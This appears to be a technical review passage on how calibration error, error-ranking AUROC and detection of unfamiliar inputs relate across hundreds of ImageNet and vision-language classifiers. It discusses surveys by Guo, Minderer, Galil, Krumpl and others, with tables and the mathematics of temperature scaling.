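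A link through features would also depend on what varies between the classifiers compared. It could appear among networks that have learned different features, but strictly increasing recalibration of one network would change ECE without changing detection AUROC. Temperature scaling and other changes of score are an intermediate case, because they can reorder inputs but can't add information that the features lack.

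## Surveys of trained models on familiar data

Neither calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other, but the two might still go together in the networks people train. Since 2017, several studies have looked for such patterns by measuring many trained networks on familiar data, mostly ImageNet photographs.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later Chuan Guo and colleagues reported the opposite for newer networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained networks on six image datasets and four document datasets, measured ECE with 15 bins, and then applied several recalibration methods. Some of their results, in percent:

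| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28 | 1.99 |
| 20 newsgroup topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02 | 4.11 |
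| Reuters news topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Before recalibration, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. Temperature scaling lowered it for 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the Reuters classifier, whose ECE was already below 1%.

The study is best known for its claim that larger, more accurate networks are worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a design from 1998, was close to its accuracy, while the much deeper ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. When Guo and colleagues varied one factor at a time, making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE on CIFAR-100, as did weakening weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also worsened the calibration of a six-layer network.

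Their explanation starts from log loss, which the network is trained to minimise. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. For instance, raising the confidence of a right answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can become very confident on its training images this way, and it is then also highly confident on new images, where more of its answers are wrong. In one training run of the 110-layer ResNet, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

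Guo and colleagues say that they "cannot claim causality", but changing only the depth tests cause better than comparing finished networks from different laboratories. Their evidence on size is limited to one type of network on one dataset. In the table, the ResNet had a slightly lower ECE than LeNet on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, though the difference means little with 10,000 test images. Nearly all of the larger network's extra calibration error was therefore general overconfidence, which adjusting a single parameter, the temperature, could remove.

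### Newer architectures in 2021

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Matthias Minderer and colleagues, covers 180 models from 16 families. By 2021 some of the most accurate image classifiers did not use convolutions, the small filters that a ResNet slides across an image, and the paper includes two such designs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence every other. MLP-Mixer combines the patches with fully connected layers. The ImageNet results use 40,000 images and 100 equal-mass bins.

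ViT and MLP-Mixer were both highly accurate and well calibrated, with or without temperature scaling, which is hard to reconcile with a general trend for better networks to be worse calibrated. The trend still held within most families, where larger models were more accurate but had a somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling. The one exception among the main families was ResNeXt-WSL, trained on social-media photographs with their hashtags, in which larger models had both higher accuracy and lower ECE.

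The amount of training data didn't explain why some families did better. BiT is a family of ResNets that are pre-trained on a large dataset before they learn the ImageNet classes. After temperature scaling, one small BiT network had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% or 1.85% when pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. For a larger one, the values were 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. A small effect could still have gone undetected, because each bin held only 400 images. At 80% accuracy, chance alone moves a bin's measured accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main cause, but described this as speculation.

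They also found that the number of bins could reverse the ranking of networks by ECE. Among BiT networks, the more accurate ones had higher ECE with few bins but lower ECE with 5,000 bins, or eight images per bin. Chance inflates ECE more for less accurate networks, and with so few images per bin this effect outweighs the real differences in calibration. Claims that accuracy helps or harms calibration therefore need checking with other bin counts, especially when the networks differ widely in accuracy.

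Minderer and colleagues then asked which network to choose when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. When both abstained on the same share of inputs, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty for mistakes and abstentions at every abstention rate up to 70%, and the same held in the other model families. This comparison is useful for choosing a network, but it doesn't measure how useful calibration is, because the penalty at a fixed abstention rate depends only on the network's answers and their order by confidence.

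### 523 ImageNet classifiers

Unlike these two studies, Galil and colleagues measured ranking. They downloaded 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries, timm and torchvision, and measured error AUROC, ECE with 15 bins, and coverage at a required accuracy. They mainly used softmax confidence as the score, and a score based on random dropout ranked errors worse. With 15 bins and at least 45,000 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE below one percentage point, so differences of several points between networks are real.

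Error AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384, had the highest value, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network that can't reach 95% accuracy at any threshold, had the lowest. One vision transformer could answer 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. No network of any other architecture could answer more than 30% at 99% accuracy.

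Vision transformers also had the best calibration, with an ECE as low as 0.5%, but not all of them did well. The good ones came from four training recipes. Transformers trained with several other recipes were unremarkable, and Galil and colleagues could not find what made the difference:

- Pre-training doesn't account for it, because one of the successful recipes uses none and still produces excellent ranking. Plex L, a modified transformer pre-trained on four billion images with reliable confidence as an explicit aim, reached an error AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen transformers pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k did better.
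- Elaborate alterations of the training images don't either, since two of the successful recipes do without them.
- The successful recipes all process 4,096 images per training step, against 2,048 or fewer in the others, but Galil and colleagues doubt that doubling this number could have such a large effect.

These results weaken the case that architecture is the main cause of good calibration. Networks of nearly the same design differed widely in calibration because of something in their training.

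### Why the correlations change sign

Across all 523 classifiers, error AUROC and ECE had a moderate rank correlation of −0.44, so networks with better calibration tended to rank their errors better too. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, the better calibrated of two networks would also have the better ranking about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was far stronger within some families, and could be positive or negative. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets and 0.76 among 28 networks of the XCiT family, a variant of the vision transformer. The best-calibrated XCiT is therefore probably one of the worst at ranking.

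Pooling networks from different families can reverse the pattern within each family, as an invented example shows. Family A has three networks with ECEs of 1%, 2% and 3% and error AUROCs of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. Family B has three with ECEs of 6%, 7% and 8% and error AUROCs of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Within each family, worse calibration goes with better ranking, and the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC is 1. Across all six networks, it is −0.54, because family A is better than family B on both measures. The pooled figure mostly reflects the difference between the families, which may come from training recipes unrelated to the trade-off within each family.

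Correlations with accuracy vary just as much. Over the whole pool, accuracy was nearly unrelated to ECE, just as it was to error AUROC (a correlation of 0.03). The table gives figures for some families. In the last column, a positive number means that more accurate networks were worse calibrated.

| Family | Networks | Accuracy and error AUROC | Accuracy and ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
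| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | −0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The 2017 claim that more accurate models are worse calibrated fits RegNetY and DLA, two convolutional families, almost perfectly. In XCiT, more accurate models are better calibrated. The near-zero figures for the pool come from combining strong trends in different directions, so they don't mean that accuracy is irrelevant to confidence.

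Some of the family figures are unreliable because they come from so few networks. Of the 43 families that Galil and colleagues list, 28 have fewer than ten networks, and several have only four. With four networks, two unrelated measures have a one in twelve chance of showing a perfect correlation of 1 or −1. The figures for XCiT and ResNet are more reliable because they come from more networks, but networks in the same family share so much of their design and training that they are hardly independent observations.

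For anyone choosing a network, the useful correlation between calibration and ranking is the one among the candidates. A hospital that can pick any public network can use the correlation across the whole pool, where good calibration is a mild sign of good ranking. An engineer who has settled on XCiT and only has to choose a size would do better to measure both.

### Distillation, and the problem of cause

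Galil and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each training method by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same training except for that method. The method that helped most was knowledge distillation, in which a network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of another trained network (the teacher) instead of learning from the correct labels alone. It improved error AUROC in almost every pair, and it had the largest median gain in error AUROC and the largest improvement in ECE of any training method they tested.

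Distilled students often had much better ranking and calibration than their teachers, so they can't simply have copied good confidences. In one set of pairs, the student was a trimmed version of its teacher, and only one of the two measures seemed to improve. Trimming without distillation brought no gain. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k made ECE slightly better on the whole and error AUROC slightly worse, so it evidently can't account for the gains from the distillation recipe that includes it.

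Comparing matched pairs removes the most obvious confounding, but it isn't an experiment. Galil and colleagues could only use pairs that someone had already trained and published, and developers mostly publish the versions that turned out accurate. Libraries also tend to hold only one training run of each version, so there is no way to tell how much ECE or error AUROC would vary between runs with different random seeds. The distillation result held consistently across many pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation works.

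The unmatched comparisons are much weaker evidence of cause, because developers choose architecture, data, training length and image alterations together, and newer networks usually differ from older ones in all of these. The pooled correlations also depend on which networks the libraries contained, so 50 EfficientNets count more than ten times as much as four networks of a rarer family. If timm had contained more XCiTs and fewer ResNets, the correlation of −0.44 would probably have been closer to zero.

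### Underconfident networks and more training data

The well-known 2017 finding that modern networks are overconfident no longer holds in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared six ImageNet classifiers from timm and found that three of them, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (9.4% versus 3.8%).

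Hekler and colleagues say this contradicts Minderer's result, since the more accurate networks were again worse calibrated. The contradiction mostly disappears after temperature scaling, which reduced the calibration error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the vision transformer. As with the 2017 ResNet, most of the error was a uniform bias, but toward underconfidence rather than overconfidence.

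Hekler and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence may come from architecture, pre-training data, or image alterations and other measures against overfitting. They don't claim to have found the source, and six networks are too few to identify it. Pre-training on a large set of labelled photographs can't be enough by itself, because the older vision transformer had that too. Their metrics (ECE, Brier score and log loss) don't isolate ranking, so the underconfident networks may rank their errors well or badly.

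Underconfidence can also make a network look robust. When Hekler and colleagues blurred or otherwise damaged the images, the ECE and accuracy of the three newer networks both fell. Damage raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets a network's underconfidence.

The ranking of architectures changed on medical images. After further training on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. The breast dataset has only 780 images in total, too few for a reliable ECE, but the skin and retinal datasets are much larger. The good calibration of vision transformers on ImageNet therefore may not carry over to other kinds of images.

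A broader survey reaches a different conclusion about training data from Minderer's. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 public ImageNet models on nine qualities, one of them calibration error. They compared matching groups of models, much as Galil and colleagues did with pairs:

- Training on ImageNet-21k instead of the standard ImageNet improved calibration for both convolutional networks and transformers. Galil and colleagues had found a slight gain in ECE, and Minderer and colleagues no consistent one.
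- Adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network, tended to make calibration worse. An earlier study of ResNets had found the opposite.
- Starting from a network that had learned from unlabelled images and then training all of it on ImageNet improved most of the nine qualities, but not calibration.

The disagreement about training data may come from temperature scaling. Minderer's clearest evidence is for scaled networks, and if more data mainly reduces general overconfidence, scaling would remove the same error and hide the benefit. Checking this explanation would require a test on one set of networks. Hesse and colleagues left out the detection of unfamiliar inputs because the result depends on the detection method used with each network. They don't measure ranking either, and no later survey of ranking or selective prediction seems to match the size of the one from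 2023, which tested networks that are now several years old.

### Vision-language classifiers

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from photographs and their captions instead of from a fixed list of classes. To classify a photograph, it compares it with a short text for each class name and applies softmax to the similarities. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. ImageNet photographs are familiar only in a loose sense, because they resemble much of CLIP's training data but come from a different collection.

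CLIP was well calibrated in the older surveys. Galil and colleagues measured an ECE of 1.3% for the best version, lower than that of 96% of the classifiers they evaluated, though this version had an extra layer trained on ImageNet labels. Better ranking can accompany worse calibration in this type of classifier too. Among nine zero-shot versions, the more accurate ones always ranked their errors better (a correlation of 1.0 between accuracy and error AUROC) but tended to be worse calibrated (0.63 between accuracy and ECE).

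Adapting CLIP can easily undo its good calibration. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of zero-shot CLIP on four variants of ImageNet with familiar classes but new or unusual images, such as sketches. Accuracy averaged 57.2% and ECE 5.0%. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the text for the classes while the classifier is in use, raised accuracy to 59.8% but also raised ECE to 12.1%. Even on the variant that most closely imitates the original ImageNet, ECE rose from 3.1% to 11.6%. A calibration figure for CLIP therefore applies only to the version and adaptation that were measured.

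How a network learns from captions may also affect its calibration. *Language as a Label* (2025) compares such models on a small task, recognising everyday postures. OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which are trained with a softmax over candidate captions, were better calibrated than SigLIP, which is trained to score each image-caption pair separately. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective. This is plausible, because SigLIP's scores aren't trained to be probabilities shared among classes, but the models also differ in other ways, and one small task can't show which difference is responsible.

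In medicine, *MVC-Bench* (2026) finds no general trade-off between accuracy and calibration for vision-language models. Higher accuracy went with lower ECE under some calibration methods and higher ECE under others, and the relationship also depended on the underlying model. The sign also changes among ImageNet families, but here each correlation is computed for one model and method across several datasets. A negative value may therefore only mean that ECE is lower on easy datasets, where there are few mistakes to be overconfident about.

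Generative vision-language models answer in text, which can include a confidence level. On reasoning tasks with images, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) finds that most models of that time were systematically overconfident, with OpenAI's o3 as the exception, and that models built for visual reasoning were somewhat better calibrated. These results can't confirm or overturn the findings on ImageNet classifiers, because a confidence level written as text doesn't come from a softmax over a fixed list of classes.

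## Surveys comparing familiar-data quality with detection of unfamiliar inputs

A few surveys have tested the same networks on familiar photographs and on photographs from new classes, so they can show whether networks that do well on one also do well on the other. The earliest claim of such a link was about accuracy rather than confidence.

### Does a good classifier make a good detector?

In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and kept the others for testing. With CIFAR-10, for example, a network learns six classes and must flag photographs from the other four. They found that accuracy on the known classes correlated closely with AUROC for detecting the held-out ones, across several training objectives and architectures and on ImageNet as well as small datasets. When they improved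 an ordinary network's accuracy through better training, its detection also improved, enough to compete with methods designed for the task.

A correlation of this kind depends on what varies between the data points. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, used the same type of test on an ordinary network with softmax confidence. Accuracy was 97.1% and detection AUROC was 91.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% and 79.8% on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. Both numbers fall because the dataset is harder, so the correlation doesn't help someone choose between two classifiers for the same classes.

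Wang and colleagues compared training methods within each dataset and found that more accurate networks were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on small datasets but worse on large ones. This reversal is weak evidence because each trend rests on only four training methods, two of which also train the network on extra images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues also added three versions of CLIP for comparison, and only one was close to the trend.

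### Eleven levels of difficulty for each classifier

Galil and colleagues tested far more networks, 525 classifiers from public libraries that sort images into the thousand ImageNet classes. They wanted to avoid a fault in an existing test set, ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that fool one network, ResNet-50. All the other networks did better on it than ResNet-50, which reflects how the images were chosen rather than how good the networks are.

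Their alternative builds a separate test for each classifier, from the larger collection ImageNet-21k:

1. Remove the thousand training classes, along with any broader or narrower terms ("bear" has to go because "brown bear" is a training class), objects that usually appear together with a training class, duplicates, and classes with fewer than 200 images.
2. Pick 200 images at random from each remaining class, 150 for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
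3. Run the classifier on the 150 images and average its softmax confidence. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
4. Sort the classes by this average and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, so that each position of the window gives one group.
5. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. Level 0 contains the 1,000 easiest classes for this classifier and level 10 the 1,000 hardest.
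6. For each level, compute detection AUROC from the 50,000 test images in the group and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) had already used this procedure on 484 classifiers. Its filtering left 12,563 classes, which gives 11,564 positions for the window. Neighbouring levels are then about 1,156 places apart, so they share no classes.

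Detection gets worse with every level, and at level 10 all the networks are close to chance. However, which classes are hard varies between networks. A few, such as the viceroy butterfly, are hardest for nearly every network, but most classes appear at every level for at least one network.

### What tailored tests can compare

Each classifier gets its own levels, so two classifiers with the same AUROC at level 5 were tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues defend this with an analogy in which a fish is tested on climbing a tree and a monkey on swimming, to see how each copes with what is hardest for it. They also argue that classifiers can be compared directly by their results at the hardest level.

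Suppose that classifier A has a detection AUROC of 0.95 on cars and 0.60 on wolves, and classifier B has 0.70 on cars and 0.85 on wolves. A's hardest class is wolves, at 0.60, and B's is cars, at 0.70. B must do at least as well on wolves as on its own hardest class, so it must be better than A on wolves. The argument doesn't show that B is better on any other class. A is much better on cars, so it is the better choice for someone who expects cars, even though it did worse at the hardest level. A similar argument works for the easiest level, but neither covers the levels in between.

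The argument also assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. Suppose all familiar images score between 0.7 and 0.9. A new class whose images all score 0.65 has an AUROC of 1. Another class with half its images at 0.95 and half at 0.25 has a lower average, 0.60, but an AUROC of 0.5. The difference is probably small for groups of a thousand classes.

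Averaging over the levels removes most of the problem. The eleven levels together contain 11,000 of the 12,563 classes, so every network's average comes from nearly the same photographs. Correlations with this average are easier to interpret than correlations at a single level.

### What goes with detection in 525 classifiers

The table gives the rank correlations with detection AUROC that Galil and colleagues found, using softmax confidence as the score. The ranges show how much the correlations vary between levels.

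| Measure on familiar data | All 525 classifiers | Most accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (levels 0 to 8) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Error AUROC | 0.40 to 0.50 (0.43 at level 5) | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Across the whole pool of networks, accuracy predicts detection better than error AUROC does, and its correlation with detection performance averaged over all levels is 0.65. If the measures followed a joint normal distribution, the more accurate of two networks would be the better detector about 73% of the time, compared with about 65% for the network with the higher error AUROC.

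Among the 105 most accurate networks, the order is reversed. Accuracy varies less among them, so it explains less of the difference in detection. Error AUROC becomes more informative: of two networks, the one with the higher error AUROC would also be the better detector about 69% to 79% of the time. This comparison is more relevant to anyone who has already ruled out the less accurate networks.

The networks rank differently on the hardest classes. Their order is nearly the same across levels 1 to 8, with correlations of at least 0.85 between any two of these levels, but the orders at levels 0 and 10 correlate at only 0.38. Accuracy is a much weaker predictor of detection at levels 9 and 10, and at level 10 error AUROC is the best predictor of all the factors tested. A network chosen for its accuracy is therefore less likely to detect unfamiliar inputs well when they closely resemble the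 training classes.

Some network families depart from the general pattern. Larger networks were better detectors among vision transformers (a correlation of 0.91 between size and detection AUROC) and ResNets (0.79), but worse in three other families. CLIP is also an exception. Its best version detected new classes better than 96% of the other networks when the score was the raw similarity between image and class name, but CLIP ranked its own errors poorly with this score. Applying softmax to the similarities improved the ranking but made detection mediocre.

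The study correlated detection AUROC with five factors: accuracy, error AUROC, parameter count, input image size and number of features. It doesn't show whether calibration predicts detection. The version with 484 classifiers tested the same five factors, although Galil and colleagues had also measured ECE for every network.

The missing correlation between ECE and detection can't be worked out from the other figures. ECE correlated at −0.44 with error AUROC in the companion survey of 523 classifiers, and error AUROC correlates at 0.43 with detection. Those two values are compatible with any correlation from −1 to 0.62.

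### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

A survey of public networks can't separate the effects of architecture, data and training recipe. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the architecture and the training data the same. All of their 56 networks are ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet-1K, and they differ in how they were trained:

- One baseline follows the original recipe and has an accuracy of 76.2%.
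- Fifteen use adversarial training, with alterations of increasing strength.
- Twenty-two alter the training images in other ways, for instance by blending two photographs.
- Seven learn their features by comparing images before they learn to classify.
- Ten use newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy.
- One keeps its spatial filters at random values.

They tested each network with 21 detectors, including softmax confidence, on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The sets fall into four categories: near, far, "extreme" (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and "synthetic" (artificial images).

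Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline and then declined. Krumpl and colleagues report rank correlations between accuracy and detection of 0.38 below the baseline, −0.08 at or above it, and 0.04 overall. Four vision transformers, also trained only on ImageNet-1K, were more accurate but no better at detection, though four models are too few to show a trend.

These correlations understate the pattern because each point is the result of one network with one detector on one category of images. The network alone accounts for 10% of the variation between points, compared with 34% for the image category, 21% for the particular pairing of network and detector, and 7% for the detector alone. Accuracy has one value per network, so even if it ranked the networks perfectly, its correlation with the individual results could hardly exceed the square root of 0.10, or about 0.31.

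The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's average detection AUROC. The correlation between accuracy and this average is 0.74 for the 29 networks below the baseline and −0.58 for the other 27. Over all 56 it is 0.01, because the positive and negative trends cancel. These correlations are calculated from the published averages and don't appear in the paper.

The large share of variation explained by the pairing of network and detector means that detection quality depends on both. A network that does well with one detector may do badly with another, so a measure taken on familiar data can't predict detection equally well for every detector.

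### Calibration and detection in the same networks

The supplement also gives the ECE of each network. Here are some of the 56, with all figures in percent:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2 | 3.6 | 89.1 |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of an image) | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| Adversarial, moderate | 73.2 | 1.6 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial, strong | 56.2 | 12.7 | 74.5 |
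| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Newer recipe, timm D | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| Newer recipe, TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |
| Random filters | 74.9 | 2.9 | 79.8 |

*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a rank correlation of −0.17 between ECE and detection AUROC, and calls ECE a poor proxy for detection. It attributes this weak trend almost entirely to the adversarial training group, where the correlation is −0.33, compared with nearly zero in the other groups.

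These figures again treat every combination of network, detector and category as a separate point. With one average per network, the correlation is −0.56. The two values agree well, since −0.56 times the ceiling of 0.31 is −0.17. The trend doesn't depend on adversarial training either. Without those 15 networks the correlation of the averages is −0.55. (These values, too, are calculated from the supplement.)

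Among these networks, ECE predicted detection much better than accuracy did. Strong adversarial training produces networks with low accuracy and high ECE, and several of the newer recipes produce networks with high accuracy and high ECE. Both groups are poor at detection, so poor detection goes with high ECE but occurs at both ends of the accuracy range.

ECE is useful only as a warning that a network may detect unfamiliar inputs poorly, though. Average detection AUROC was 87.4% for the 36 networks with an ECE below 4%, and 81.2% for the other 20. Among the 36, networks with higher ECE detected slightly better (correlation 0.15). The network with random filters and the one trained with timm D are well calibrated but detect worse than most of the others. In one series of adversarially trained networks, ECE fell from 3.5% to 1.6% as the alterations grew from none to moderate, but detection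 AUROC fell from 88.9% to 87.5%.

High calibration error may warn of poor detection only when the networks have not been recalibrated. An ECE above 40% is a sign that nobody had recalibrated these networks, and temperature scaling would probably remove much of that error. Scaling would have little effect on detectors that use softmax confidence and none on those that use distances between features, so the poor detectors could then look as well calibrated as the good ones.

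This is likely because the training that harms detection also seems to raise ECE. In networks trained with MixUp, CutMix or TorchVision 2, the features of different images lie closer together, and the maximum logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. With nature photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, the FPR@95 of the maximum logit was 31% for the baseline, 58% for MixUp, 71% for CutMix and 78% for TorchVision 2.

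### Why the surveys disagree

Galil and colleagues found that more accurate networks are usually better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while Krumpl and colleagues found no overall relationship between accuracy and detection. The two surveys are relevant to different practical decisions. Someone choosing among public networks can pick a larger one, which in many network families improves both accuracy and detection. If the architecture is fixed, accuracy can improve only through the training recipe, and some of the recipes that improve it most are bad for detection.

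The choice of detector matters as well. Familiar images consist of those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, so with an accuracy of $a$,

$$\text{detection AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare unfamiliar images with the familiar images in each group. Krumpl and colleagues give both terms, averaged over their networks, for three detectors: softmax confidence, the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, and GRAM, which checks statistics of the features in several layers. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to two levels of accuracy, leaving both terms unchanged. All figures are in percent.

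| Detector | Right answers vs. unfamiliar | Wrong answers vs. unfamiliar | Detection AUROC at 60% accuracy | Detection AUROC at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7 | 67.7 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With softmax confidence, 20 more points of accuracy add almost 5 points of detection AUROC, even if the network gets no better at separating either correctly or incorrectly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The gain comes from having fewer misclassified images, which are harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. With GRAM, the gain is zero. A survey that relies on softmax confidence will therefore tend to find a stronger link between accuracy and detection than one that averages over many detectors.

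GRAM was one of the best detectors overall, but its error AUROC is 50%, so its scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The correlation between error AUROC and detection in the 525 classifiers is for softmax confidence used both to rank errors and to detect unfamiliar inputs. There is no reason to expect it to hold when a detector like GRAM is used for the detection.

The two surveys also use different unfamiliar images. All the new classes in the larger survey come from ImageNet-21k, so their photographs resemble the training data in style. Two of the four categories in the ResNet-50 survey consist of digits, clothing and artificial images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. This difference can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because the rise and fall appeared in all four categories, including for near inputs.

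Pre-training is a more serious problem, because many of the public networks, including most of the successful vision transformers, had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the supposedly new classes with their labels. Galil and colleagues found that this pre-training improved detection, and at the easiest levels it helped more than any other method they compared. In the earlier version, they had expected such exposure to do harm, and they did see worse detection at the harder levels. Some of the correlation with accuracy may therefore come from pre-trained networks both being more accurate and having been trained on the test classes. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

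### Accuracy as a common cause

A measure of confidence may correlate with detection only because both depend on accuracy. A more accurate network might rank its errors better and detect new classes better even if the two abilities are otherwise unrelated. In that case, a user who already knew the network's accuracy would learn nothing more about detection from its error AUROC.

One check is to calculate the correlation that remains when accuracy is held constant. For two measures $x$ and $y$ and accuracy $a$, this partial correlation is

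$$\rho_{xy \cdot a} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xa}\,\rho_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xa}^2)(1-\rho_{ya}^2)}}$$

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with detection, so it would need a correlation of about 0.66 with error AUROC to account by itself for the correlation of 0.43 between error AUROC and detection. In the companion survey, the correlation between accuracy and error AUROC was 0.03. Holding accuracy constant therefore raises the correlation between error AUROC and detection from 0.43 to between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on which level's figure for accuracy is used. This calculation is rough because it combines results from two slightly different sets of networks, but it fits the finding that error AUROC was a better guide among the most accurate fifth, where accuracy varied less.

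Using softmax confidence for both tasks also does not automatically produce the correlation. If a network's wrong answers move down the confidence ranking while everything else stays in place, error AUROC improves but detection AUROC gets worse, because the wrong answers become harder to separate from unfamiliar images. The correlation is positive despite this effect.

Besides accuracy, recipe and size could also be common causes. The same few recipes for vision transformers produced the best networks on both measures. In the 484-model version of the survey, error AUROC and detection correlated at 0.74 among vision transformers, but this could largely reflect size, because larger vision transformers were also better detectors, and in the successful recipes the more accurate ones ranked their errors better.

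The ResNet-50s allow a more direct check of calibration, because nine of them have almost the same accuracy, between 77.1% and 77.7%. The five with an ECE below 4% have detection AUROCs from 88.1% to 89.7%, and the four with an ECE above 6% have detection AUROCs from 79.0% to 86.4%. ECE therefore separates the better detectors from the worse ones here, which accuracy can't do. Within the second group, however, the two networks with an ECE of about 6.5% detect worse than the two at 12.9% and 20.4%. Nine networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but in them, as in the full set of 56, a high ECE was a reason to suspect poor detection, though its exact value was little help in predicting how poor it would be.

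## Changing the confidence score on a fixed network

Differences in accuracy, size or training recipe may explain why some networks are better than others at both ranking and detection. Comparing confidence scores on a single network removes these explanations. The network's answers don't depend on which score is used, so any change in error AUROC or detection AUROC must come from the score.

### Fitting a temperature

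Temperature scaling needs labelled familiar inputs that the network didn't train on. For each of their 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues used 5,000 validation images, balanced across the classes, and kept the other 45,000 for testing. The procedure looks for the temperature $T$ with the lowest log loss on the held-out inputs:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^{(T)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

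Here $p^{(T)}_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability of the true class after dividing the logits by $T$. At the best temperature the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p^{(T)}_k(x_i)\, z_k(x_i)$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the scaled probabilities were correct. In an overconfident network, the right side is too large at $T=1$, and raising the temperature lowers it until the two sides match. For example, a two-class network whose logits always differ by 4 has a confidence of 0.982. If its predictions are right 90% of the time, the best temperature is 1.82, which lowers its confidence to 0.90.

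Real networks are overconfident in some predictions but not in others, and temperature scaling applies the same temperature to all of them. As a result, lowering log loss can raise ECE. The table shows an invented two-class network that is right 90% of the time at both of its confidence levels. Its fitted temperature is 1.18.

| Share of predictions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
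|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.866 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| **ECE** | | **0.010** | **0.040** |
| **Log loss** | | **0.362** | **0.356** |

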